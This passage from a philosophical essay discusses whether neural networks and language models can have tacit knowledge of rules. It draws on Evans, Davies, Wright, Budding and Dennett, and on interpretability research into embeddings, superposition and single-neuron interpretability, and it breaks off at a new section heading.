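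Syst doesn't need a written copy of any rule. Its component for initial "b" can be a mechanism that responds when "b" comes first and triggers the right sound, much as a coin sorter separates coins by size without containing a written rule about diameters. Even a system that stores its rules as sentences needs some mechanism of this kind to read and apply them, because if every such mechanism needed written instructions of its own, the regress would never end. A stored sentence isn't sufficient for tacit knowledge either. If we added a perfect statement of the fifteen rules to List's memory but it never affected a pronunciation, List would have no more tacit knowledge of the rules than before.

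On this account, tacit knowledge depends on which components of a system take part in which responses, so nobody can establish it by searching the system for sentences. Like Davies, Budding requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings, but doesn't require the components between them to have their own interpretation.

### Learning, loss and revision

Since the theories differ about causes, evidence about causes can distinguish them. Evans suggested looking at how people learn a language. Suppose a learner is taught the ten sentences that contain "F" and the ten that contain "a", which make nineteen in all because "Fa" belongs to both groups. She has then met every word and can compare sentences to work out what each word contributes. If she has, or is acquiring, the structure of T2, she should be able to understand the other 81 sentences without further teaching. If her understanding has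 the structure of T1, she needs to be taught each of those 81 sentences separately.

According to Wright, Evans would also have counted it as strong evidence for T2 if people who lose the ability to understand one sentence, through illness or forgetting, tend to lose the others that share its words. Someone who lost the state for "a" would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it, while someone with a separate state for each of the 100 sentences could lose "Fa" and keep "Ga".

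A third theory, T3, is much closer to T2, but it has no compositional axiom. Instead, each predicate's axiom covers the coupling of that predicate with a name. Under the axiom for "F", for example, a sentence that couples "F" with any name is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald.

| Theory | Axioms | What one changed component affects |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100, one per sentence | 1 sentence |
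| T2 | 21, for ten names, ten predicates and the coupling | 10 sentences for a word, all 100 for the coupling |
| T3 | 20, for ten names and ten predicates with the coupling built in | 10 sentences |

T3 has about five per cent fewer axioms than T2, and Davies's 1987 paper is subtitled "Can a 5% Difference Matter?" He thought it could, because speakers with the two structures would revise their understanding differently. If the community started using these sentences to talk about the past, "Fa" would mean that John was bald. A speaker with the structure of T2 could adjust all 100 sentences by changing the one component for the coupling. A speaker with the structure of T3 would have to make the same change ten times, because changing the component for "F" shifts only ten sentences and leaves "Ga" in the present tense.

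Davies also brought in revision because patterns of loss can mislead. As *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts, he imagined a speaker, C, whose internal theory is T1. C stores the 100 theorems in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, and two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. When the supply fails, C loses whole groups of sentences, exactly as if a word had dropped out of a theory like T2. C still doesn't have tacit knowledge of T2, because the nutrients sustain the cells regardless of what they store. If C learned that "Fa" is about Harry, the nutrient supply would not change "Ga", whereas a speaker with the structure of T2 would revise all ten sentences containing "a" together.

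The same essay doubts that this closes the gap, since there might be a nutrient story for revision too. Suppose C had a copying device that responded to any change in an entry for "a" by altering the other nine entries to match. C would then learn, forget and revise like a speaker with the structure of T2, while still answering each question from a separate cell. This weakens revision as evidence, but it doesn't undermine Davies's condition, which concerns what causes C's answers. The answers to "Fa" and "Ga" still have separate causes, as an investigator could discover by blocking the copying device and altering one cell.

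The essay's deeper objection is that Davies never fully explained what makes a process sensitive to information rather than merely causal. He needed that distinction to dismiss the nutrients example, and the mirroring condition alone doesn't provide it.

### What this offers Quine

On Davies's account, one of two equivalent sets of rules guides a speaker if her processing of different sentences has a shared cause wherever their derivations from that set share an axiom. This gives a definite sense to Quine's question of whether the sentence ABC divides into AB and C or into A and BC. The first division is the real one if some component of her processing is involved wherever AB occurs as a unit, and no component does the same for BC.

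Johnson and Lepore distinguish two readings of Quine's demand for evidence. The weaker one, which Davies calls "Quine's challenge", requires only a description of evidence that could favour one of two equivalent grammars. For example, in some possible world, people under hypnosis write down the grammar they use. The stronger reading, which is more plausibly what Quine meant, requires evidence that actual speakers have one grammar and not another, and the hypnosis example provides none. Evans and Davies easily meet the weaker demand, but they meet the stronger one only where somebody has collected data about learning, loss or the mechanism itself. Evans thought that a neurophysiological explanation of comprehension would let us simply see which theory was correct. Wright doubts this, because data about learning and loss would help decide which neurophysiological theory to accept.

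For networks, Budding would answer Quine by experiment, changing one component to see whether many answers change or only one.

Some rivals to T2 still satisfy the mirroring condition. In one such theory, "a" denotes John's birth certificate and "F" applies to the birth certificates of bald people. This theory makes "Fa" true in the same circumstances as T2 does, since John is bald if and only if his birth certificate belongs to someone bald. It also has 21 axioms, and its derivations use them in the same places. The mirroring condition can't distinguish this theory from T2, because it concerns only which axioms the derivations share. It does exclude rivals with the wrong structure, such as T1 and T3, and Quine's two grammars of English differ in structure in this way.

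### Wright's objections

Wright accepts that data about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doesn't see why they should lead anyone to adopt T2. A theorist could keep T1 and add hypotheses about causes, such as that a single brain state contributes to the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". T1 would then describe what she understands, and the hypotheses would describe the underlying causal structure. Neither includes an axiom about what "a" denotes, so Wright asks why a theory about causes should mention denotation at all.

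According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Alexander Miller replies that the subject matter of the individual axioms matters less than Wright supposes. If the standards for a satisfactory theory ensure that it yields the meanings of sentences, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. This is a fair point about what to call the theory, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer T2.

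Revision gives a better one. If our speaker discovers that "Fa" is about Harry, the hypothesis of a shared state suggests that the meaning of "Ga" may change too, but not what it will become. T2 leads us to expect that "Ga" will now be true if and only if Harry is happy. It also leads us to expect that if she learns an eleventh predicate from a few examples, she will understand it when it occurs with the other names. Wright could add hypotheses about what the shared state contributes to each sentence, but if they supported all the same predictions, they would contain everything in the axiom that "a" denotes John except the word "denotes". So Wright's objection defeats the idea that patterns of shared causes alone justify axioms about denotation, but it is much weaker once we also consider what each cause contributes.

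Wright also noticed that Evans wrote of 20 states, although T2 has 21 axioms. The missing state is the one for the compositional axiom. On Evans's definitions, anyone with the dispositions for "F" and "a" is already disposed to understand "Fa", so she needs no additional disposition to combine the words. But T2 could not yield any theorems without the compositional axiom, so Evans's dispositions don't seem to correspond to T2's axioms.

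This is right about Evans's definitions, which fit T3 at least as well as T2. But Davies's condition gives the compositional axiom something to correspond to. All 100 derivations in T2 use that axiom, so a speaker who tacitly knows T2 must have a component that takes part in her response to every sentence. If she has only the 20 components for words, and each component for a predicate does its own combining, she tacitly knows T3. Which theory she knows is therefore an empirical question, and possibly a difficult one, because damage to a component used for every sentence would look much like a general loss of language.

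Wright also objects that Evans's account is circular, because it defines tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright concedes that we understand words in this interdependent way, but he thinks that anyone who ascribes a disposition should be able to specify independently what triggers it and what it leads to. Heal's version of Davies's condition avoids the problem because it refers only to the explicit inputs and outputs and the elements that mediate between them. An investigator can find out that one component serves the ten sentences containing "a" without first knowing what the speaker tacitly knows about "F".

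Wright preferred a different model, the homing pigeon. To understand how pigeons find their way, we might first devise a program that takes the features a pigeon can sense and calculates which way to fly. We could do this by reasoning alone, and nobody who did it would think that pigeons know the program. Scientists would then investigate how the bird embodies the program. Wright saw no reason why the states that embody a program should correspond one to one with its axioms.

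Miller argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this proposal presupposes Evans's and Davies's account instead of undercutting it. Wright admits that somebody urgently needs to explain what it is for a system to embody information, and the mirroring condition is an attempt to do so. One can relax the one-to-one match a little, for instance by letting two components correspond to one axiom. But if a system needed no pattern of shared causes to embody a theory, List would embody the fifteen letter-sound rules, and the difference between List and Syst would disappear.

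### Look-up tables, stomachs and spare hearts

Another worry is that Davies's condition misclassifies systems. A look-up table like List's fails it because it lacks shared causes. Davies thought that networks with distributed representation also fail it, because their pattern of activation for a word varies with the context. In *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998), Schröder objected that this puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, which seems wrong. A table that contains nineteen of Evans's sentences has no entry for the other 81, while a trained network may well handle sentences that were absent from its training data.

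Schröder proposed revising causal systematicity so that it separates the two. The revision draws on the idea that one structure can give a thing several dispositions, as the structure of copper makes it both ductile and a good conductor. In a network, a single set of weights could then underlie the dispositions corresponding to many rules. Schröder also suggested that an implicit rule might be psychologically real even if it has no causal effect of its own.

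Davies can reply that his condition tests for one kind of structure, and that two systems can both lack it while differing in every other way that matters. A network that generalises is more interesting than a lookup table, but that doesn't mean the network has tacit knowledge of these particular rules. This reply is consistent, and a realist who requires each piece of knowledge to have its own cause should probably accept it.

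It creates a problem, though. Evans offered success with new sentences as evidence of shared causes for individual words. If a distributed network can achieve that success without such causes, the evidence from learning is weaker than he supposed, and weakest for the systems to which people now most want to apply it. Schröder's last suggestion creates a more serious problem. If a rule can be real without any causal effect of its own, something other than causes must determine which of two equivalent rules is real, and Quine's question is open again.

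Other critics think the account ascribes tacit knowledge too readily. Johnson and Lepore discuss a familiar argument that whatever justifies ascribing tacit knowledge to speakers would also justify ascribing it to the digestive system, which "accepts" some foods and "rejects" others by principles that nobody could state by introspection. Davies's requirement about inputs and outputs excludes this case because food, unlike a sentence, isn't about anything, so digestion has no pattern of meanings for its causal structure to mirror.

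Heal found a case that the requirement doesn't exclude. She imagines having a spare heart on which unconscious mechanisms run experiments. When someone asks what will happen to a man's heart after three flights of stairs, the mechanisms put the spare heart through something similar, and the answer "120 beats per minute" comes to mind. The inputs and outputs have meanings, and the spare heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a whole class of answers, just as separate axioms would. By Davies's condition, she would have a tacit theory of hearts.

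Heal accepts this result but sees two differences from ordinary tacit knowledge. The owner can't forget part of the theory, and the theory is bound to be true as long as other people's hearts are like the spare one. If anything, these differences make it better than ordinary tacit knowledge. A realist about networks could accept the result too, since a network that answered questions about hearts by running a small working model of one would seem to know something about them. However, the muscle of the spare heart pumps without obviously representing anything about muscle in other people. Its place in the pattern of causes is the same whether or not it represents anything, so that pattern cannot determine what, if anything, it represents.

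## Whether distributed networks can have such a structure

Davies doubted that neural networks could satisfy his condition. He argued in papers from 1989 and 1990 that networks with distributed representation lack the shared causes that tacit knowledge requires, so it is at best approximately true that such a network tacitly knows a rule. Budding replies that today's language models can have tacit knowledge. She is right that Davies's argument doesn't rule this out, but her reason is not enough by itself.

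### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Davies's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system tacitly knows a rule only if one causal common factor takes part in all the responses that fall under the rule.
2. One mechanism can respond to all the relevant inputs only if they share a property that sets it going.
3. In a network with distributed representation, inputs with a common meaning share no such property.
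4. So a network of this kind has no causal common factor for the rule, and does not strictly have tacit knowledge of it.

Davies called the property in the second step "syntactic". Budding explains that Davies meant any physical property of an input that determines what the input causes, rather than grammar. A coin sorter can treat all two-euro coins alike because they have the same diameter. A symbolic computer program can treat all statements about coffee alike because the symbol for coffee has the same form in each.

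The third step draws on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1988 described how a distributed network might represent coffee. Subtracting the network's pattern of activations for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee, but this pattern includes features like hot brown liquid in the shape of the inside of a cup. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a pattern with dry grounds instead of hot liquid. The network therefore has a family of similar patterns for coffee, and no single pattern need occur in all of them. Smolensky wrote of a "dimension shift" between the terms we use to state rules, such as "coffee" and "cup", and the much finer features the network uses to compute.

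Because the patterns resemble one another, the network will process them in similar ways, and a rule about coffee may predict the network's behaviour well. Davies therefore allowed that an ascription of tacit knowledge could be approximately true. He also inferred that if some human thinking is strictly systematic, a distributed network can't be the whole account of it.

### Budding's weaker condition

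Budding finds three constraints in Davies's work: semantic description, causal systematicity, and syntactic structure. Semantic description requires inputs and outputs to have meanings, and language models easily satisfy it because they take in and produce text. Budding accepts causal systematicity as Davies stated it. Syntactic structure requires inputs with similar meanings to share a property that leads to the same processing. She relaxes this requirement so that the inputs don't need an identical property, as long as the network maps them to nearby points.

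The network does this, she argues, with its embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers called embeddings. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The lists $(3,1)$ and $(2,1)$ have a cosine of about 0.99, so they point in nearly the same direction, while $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ have a cosine of 0. According to Budding, this kind of closeness leads to similar inputs being processed in similar ways. As evidence, she cites experiments in which researchers edited one fact in a model and its answers to paraphrases changed too. But she grants that it is hard to confirm that the processing pathways are identical.

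At the embedding layer, language models do better than her condition requires. In a standard transformer, this layer gives a token the same list of numbers every time, apart from information about position that some designs add. The word "coffee" therefore starts out the same in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and the patterns diverge only when attention layers bring in the surrounding words. So prompts that use the same name for a landmark share a property in Davies's strict sense. But "Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower stands in the city of ..." doesn't contain the name "Eiffel Tower". Any property this prompt shares with the others has to arise in later layers, where context has already changed the patterns.

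### Whether closeness guarantees a shared cause

A machine could store 1,000 prompts about landmarks, each with its own answer. It converts any new prompt into a point, finds the nearest stored prompt and returns that prompt's answer. Prompts about the Eiffel Tower lie close together, so the machine answers "Paris" even to wordings it doesn't store. It meets Budding's weaker condition on inputs, but has no causal common factor for the Eiffel Tower. If an engineer changes one stored answer to "Berlin", the machine's answer changes only for the prompts nearest to that entry. The mechanism that measures distances affects all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, but it isn't specific to them, because it also affects the answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

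One might hope that a neural network differs from this machine because its layers are continuous functions. If $F$ is the function from an input point to the activations in some later layer, then typically, for inputs within a limited range,

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

where $L$ is the greatest factor by which the layers can stretch a difference. Sufficiently close inputs must therefore produce similar activations. But $L$ may be large, and it had better not be too small, because the network has to separate the Eiffel Tower from the Brandenburg Gate, which are both famous landmarks in European capitals and so probably not far apart. The bound also applies to results and leaves open which units produce them. Two nearby inputs can fall on either side of a unit's threshold, so that the unit contributes to one answer and not to the other.

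Closeness isn't necessary for a shared cause either. Here are some invented activations for a layer with three units:

| Input | Activations | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee in a cup | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Coffee in a can | (0, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Coffee on the bush | (1, 0, 2) | 3 |
| Tea in a cup | (2, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Soup in a can | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

Each unit has a different activation for each coffee pattern. The pattern for coffee in a cup is closer to the pattern for tea in a cup (a distance of about 1.4) than to the one for coffee in a can (about 2.4). But a single unit in the next layer could add up the three activations and respond whenever the total exceeds 2. It would respond to coffee in all three settings and to neither of the other inputs.

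The gap in Davies's argument is therefore in the third step. Smolensky's example shows that the patterns for coffee may have no part in common, but they can still share a property that determines what they cause, such as a high sum. A shared property counts only if a mechanism in the network responds to it, because every collection of patterns has some mathematical property in common. Whether such a mechanism exists varies by network and by rule, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

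Budding treats causal systematicity as a separate constraint from closeness in embedding space, and relies on the editing experiments to support it. Closeness helps explain how a network could come to process similar prompts together, but the evidence that it does has to come from the experiments. She also warns that the common factors may have blurred boundaries or extend over several layers.

### What an approximately true ascription is true of

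Suppose researchers find a component that contributes to 95% of a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower and slightly affects its answers about other towers. The model nearly meets Davies's condition. An instrumentalist can still say that the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is, since a useful summary can have exceptions, but it is less obvious that a realist can say so.

In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark (1990) describes a standard view among neural network researchers, due to Smolensky, which he calls "Newtonian". On this view, a theory stated in ordinary rules describes an idealised subset of what the network does, much as Newton's laws describe the motions of planets well enough for most purposes, but tacit knowledge of those rules does not explain the network's behaviour. This view concedes the dispute to the instrumentalist, because it treats the rules as only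 a convenient description. Clark contrasts it with a "rogue" view, on which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, does embody the rules. For example, a network might answer most prompts by loose resemblance to its training data but also contain a mechanism that uses landmarks. A realist could cite that mechanism as grounds for ascribing knowledge, for the answers it helps to produce.

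The component in the 95% case suggests another way to be a realist. "The Earth is a sphere" is nearly correct, although the Earth is about a third of one per cent wider at the equator than from pole to pole. The statement describes the Earth's shape and is more than a useful way to predict sunsets. Likewise, "one mechanism lies behind the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower" can be a nearly correct statement about causes. It would not be nearly correct for the machine with 1,000 stored prompts, even if all that machine's answers were right.

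A realist can accept approximate truth as long as the approximation concerns the causes inside the system as well as its outputs. This leaves no sharp boundary, because there are many intermediate cases between a network with one mechanism for a fact and a network with a separate mechanism for each prompt. A realist who accepts a 95% match has to explain how to treat a 60% match. It seems better to accept that tacit knowledge comes in degrees than to insist on a perfect match that few physical systems would achieve.

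### Explanations as claims about tacit knowledge

This question also matters to engineers. Lam's *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* proposes that any explanation of an AI system's behaviour expresses a rule, and that if researchers can localise the rule inside the system, we can take the system to know it tacitly. One such rule is "The classifier labels a picture as a horse if it contains the watermark". A statistical method could produce the same rule by comparing inputs and outputs, but it would show only that the classifier's behaviour conforms to the rule. On this proposal, researchers would also have to find where the classifier detects the watermark.

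The proposal assumes that such a structure exists, and Budding points out that Lam does not show that networks can have tacit knowledge. If Davies's third step were right, explanations of this kind would never be strictly true of a distributed network. But a mechanism spread over thousands of units can still be a causal common factor if it helps produce all the relevant answers, so localising a rule needn't mean finding it in one small place.

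Lam looks for components with an interpretation, which is more than Davies required. According to Budding, a component might lack one either because nobody has interpreted it yet or because no description in terms of meaning would fit it, even in principle. She adds that the second possibility depends partly on the vocabulary available, since technical terms might describe a structure that everyday words can't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also says that some concepts may have no natural human description, and observes that most research concentrates on concepts people readily understand.

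### Superposition

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that when a layer uses superposition to represent more features than it has neurons, the directions for those features can't all be perpendicular to one another.

With two neurons, for example, there is room for only two perpendicular directions. But a network could fit in three features by placing their directions 120° apart:

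$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later unit measures the first feature by taking the dot product of the activations with $d_1$. If only the second feature is present, the result is $-\tfrac12$ instead of 0, and a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 removes the error. If both features are present, the result is $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, so the arrangement works best when features rarely occur together. Errors also shrink as layers get wider. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64.

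Superposition doesn't stop a direction from being a causal common factor, because a later mechanism can respond to the direction as a whole. But it makes the other half of Davies's mirroring condition harder to meet. That half requires a component to contribute only where its own axiom applies, and in superposition every feature slightly disturbs the reading of others. Budding mentions this as a reason why changing one fact in a model might damage its answers about something else. By Davies's standard, then, superposition is another reason to expect approximate rather than strict tacit knowledge.

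It also made researchers pessimistic about interpreting single neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published online in 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 learned features, and judged the neurons significantly less interpretable because a typical neuron became active in several unrelated contexts.

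### The case for cleaner neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. The best-known neuron with unrelated jobs, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped find a circuit in that model that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, but now says that no later part of the network reads that combination. With ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

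Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Apparent jumbles often result from gradual growth. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata says the 90% figure is uncertain because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing.

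*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, puts more weight on causes. The researchers sorted the activity of each neuron in a newer Qwen model into modes, according to what drives the neuron and how later parts of the network use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying on each pass through the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

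That still leaves many neurons in use. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything involved in predicting a token, including grammar and style, so they don't measure how many neurons a single fact requires.

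Facts were one of the subjects of Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it active. A neuron $i$ adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers $w_i$, to the running total that later layers use:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } i = a_i(x)\,w_i$$

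The prompt $x$ changes the amount and sometimes the sign of a neuron's contribution, but $w_i$ stays the same. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) is less encouraging about GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It identified 27 individually interpretable neurons and found that they direct the flow of processing. It classed about 3,040 others as entangled and took these to carry the content. GPT-2 is much older than the models in the Goodfire and Anthropic studies, so the findings may differ partly because some networks have cleaner structure than others.

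### What clean neurons would change

If most neurons have one main job, superposition is a smaller obstacle to tacit knowledge than Budding feared. A component made of such neurons could contribute to answers about one fact without disturbing answers about many others. And if one neuron responded to coffee in every context, inputs about coffee would share a property beyond that point in the network, in exactly the sense Davies wanted, so there would be no need to weaken the constraint of syntactic structure.

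But a neuron can be clean without being a common factor. Suppose a model has 50 neurons for the Eiffel Tower, one for the tower in travel guides, another for the tower in engineering texts, and so on. Each would count as clean because it responds only to the tower. If a different one produced the answer "Paris" in each context, the model would have 50 separate causes for its answers and no tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris. Cammarata's figure measures whether a neuron responds to only one thing, while Davies's condition also requires the same mechanism to produce the answer on every relevant prompt.

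A neuron can also be a common factor for saying a word rather than for knowing a particular fact. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" in response to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is easy to understand, but switching it off could affect both answers, even though the two facts have only the name in common. A causal common factor for one of these facts would have to contribute to answers about that fact but not to answers about the other.

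Their finding that models recall facts through several paths matters more for Davies's argument than the share of clean neurons. If all the paths contribute whenever a prompt concerns the fact, together they make up one mechanism and satisfy his condition. If different wordings of the question use different paths, the model is closer to the machine with the stored prompts. Researchers could distinguish these cases by switching off one path at a time and checking whether the effect is the same for every wording.

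## Dennett and other positions between realism and instrumentalism

By Davies's condition, a model doesn't tacitly know where the Eiffel Tower is if it uses a different path for each wording of the question, however reliably it answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would have said that the model may still believe the tower is in Paris, and that this is an objective fact about it. His view satisfies the instrumentalist reading because an ascription has to fit what the system does, not how it works inside. But he refused to call beliefs mere fictions. Fictionalists accept that label, while the philosopher Frances Egan holds that the mechanisms are real but that the theorist supplies part of their content.

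### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we chose. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Hardly anyone can predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but a decent player can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

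Interpretationism turns this method into a theory of belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Goldstein and Lederman's version, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. This seems too broad, since we could predict a stone's behaviour by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett excludes such cases by requiring that talk of beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. The stone fails this test because its supposed desire adds nothing to the physical explanation.

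### Real patterns

If beliefs are whatever makes prediction work, are they really there? Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers with pictures of black and white dots. Each picture started as the same set of stripes, and a program then added a different amount of noise. Someone could transmit a picture of 900 dots one dot at a time, using 900 bits. Or they could send a short rule for the stripes together with a list of exceptions. If each dot has a probability $p$ of being wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about

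$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]\ \text{bits}$$

That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 if 10% are wrong, and 730 if 25% are wrong. At 50% it is the full 900, and no trace of the stripes remains. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one has found it. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) accordingly describes these patterns as regularities that exist objectively because of mathematical facts about compression.

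Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are also abstract. He says centres of gravity count as real because they are good abstract objects. Not every abstract object deserves a place in science. Dennett's example is his "lost sock center", which he defines as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It has the same metaphysical status as a centre of gravity but is useless.

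The landmark network's answers contain a real pattern in this sense. A list of its answers to 1,000 prompts has 1,000 entries, while three rules, one for each landmark, yield the same answers. If the network made a few mistakes, listing them would lengthen the description, but the pattern would remain. The rules by country are a worse description of this network because they are slightly longer, with three entries for the landmarks and two for the capitals.

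For a full-sized model the comparison can have the opposite result. For example, a model might answer four questions about each of 30 landmarks spread across two countries: the currency, official language, head of state and dialling code of the country the landmark is in. A description by landmark needs $30 \times 4 = 120$ entries, and a description by country needs $30 + 2 \times 4 = 38$. Dennett would therefore have good reason to say that the model has beliefs about which country each landmark is in, even if no step in its processing corresponds to a country.

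### How this differs from Dummett and Evans

Dummett's 1976 account is close to Dennett's because both leave out the mechanism. But Dummett offered the theory of meaning as a way of representing an ability, and later described this as "feigning" to attribute knowledge, whereas Dennett thinks an ascription that captures a real pattern is simply true.

Dummett and Dennett also both imagined Martians who can predict people's movements from physics alone. Dummett's Martian doesn't understand chess because it doesn't grasp the players' purposes. Dennett's Martians don't notice that a stockbroker can place the same order by telephone, by letter or by a nod, and that countless different physical events would have had the same effect on the market. According to Dennett, they miss a regularity in the world that they would need the intentional stance to see.

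Like Dennett, Evans wanted ascriptions to be objectively true, but he thought facts inside the speaker make them true. Two speakers who understand every sentence in the same way may therefore differ in their tacit knowledge. For Dennett, they have the same beliefs because they share the same pattern. He also accepted that one observer might describe a person using a simple pattern with many exceptions, while another used a complicated pattern with few. If both descriptions predict equally well, he thought, no further fact decides which beliefs the person really has. Quine could have accepted this answer to his question about the two grammars.

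### Useful fictions

Fictionalists hold that talk of representations is useful but not literally true. Some of it is correct only by the standards of a story, as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is. Ramstead and colleagues trace the motive to the philosopher Mark Sprevak, who saw two options. We can trust that someone will eventually explain in physical terms how a brain state comes to be about something, which nobody has yet managed, or we can stop taking such talk at face value. Giving it up altogether would hamper scientists, who rely on representations to explain how animals pursue goals and make decisions. Fictionalism lets them keep using it without assuming that a physical explanation will be found.

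A fictionalist would use the sentence "the network knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to predict the network's answers, but would deny that it is literally true. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a version of this position on which pretending that models have beliefs makes it easier to converse with them but doesn't commit anyone to the existence of those beliefs. Fictionalists and Dennett can agree about every prediction and disagree only about whether the ascription is true. Part of that disagreement is about what "know" means, since a pattern in the answers is not enough if the word requires a mental state.

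But unlike the Holmes stories, the story about Paris correctly predicts new answers. A rival story in which the network believes that the tower is in Berlin does not, and a fictionalist needs to explain the difference. The explanation would have to cite either the pattern in the network's answers or the mechanism behind them, and Dennett or a realist could then say that the ascription was already about that pattern or mechanism.

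### Real mechanisms with a gloss

On Egan's view, the mechanism is real and computes a mathematical function, and this mathematical description provides the explanation. The claim that a state represents an edge or a city is an "informal gloss", useful for connecting the computation with the task that interests the theorist. Ramstead and colleagues set out an argument for this kind of restraint about content. If we must know what the system is doing before we can say what a state represents, then what the system is doing provides the explanation, and the content adds nothing to it.

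In the landmark network, a middle layer turns one list of numbers into another, and a later unit adds some of them up. Suppose railway engineers found that the same weights happened to control a set of signals, with inputs from track sensors instead of words and with "left" and "right" in place of "Paris" and "Berlin". Every multiplication would be the same. On Egan's view, the explanation of how the device gets from input to output would also be the same, and only the gloss would change. She can therefore agree with realists that an internal state produces the answer, while denying that the state's being about Paris is a further fact that helps to cause it.

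This fits much of what researchers do when they isolate a component and then choose a label for it, but error poses a difficulty. If the network places the Brandenburg Gate in Paris, its units have still multiplied and added correctly. The answer is wrong only under the gloss, which interprets it as being about a gate. Engineers who want to correct the network care about this kind of error, so they need the gloss. Egan can reply that a gloss is meant to serve purposes like theirs.

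### Dennett's influence on AI research

Machine learning researchers mostly took up Dennett's position because it let them get on with their experiments. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) borrows his argument that we might as well call a raccoon's state a belief, because we will still reason about it as we reason about beliefs if we call it a "registration" or a "data-structure". Hase and colleagues chose "belief" over "knowledge" because a model may contain plenty of knowledge for its users, but it is harder to say that the model itself has justified true beliefs.

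They then tested whether the models behaved like believers. A model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "Vipers are vertebrates" and "A viper has a brain". Models with about 100 million parameters gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time, and when the researchers changed one belief, unrelated beliefs often changed too. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. The result also counts against the common complaint that almost anything can pass Dennett's test, since these models passed only in part even though they had been trained specifically to check facts or answer questions.

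Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. More recently, DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argued that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* similarly concludes that every viable version of the theory implies that language agents (language models set up to pursue goals) have beliefs and desires. One can read that as a discovery about agents or as an argument against the theory.

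### Whether a model is literally 75% confident

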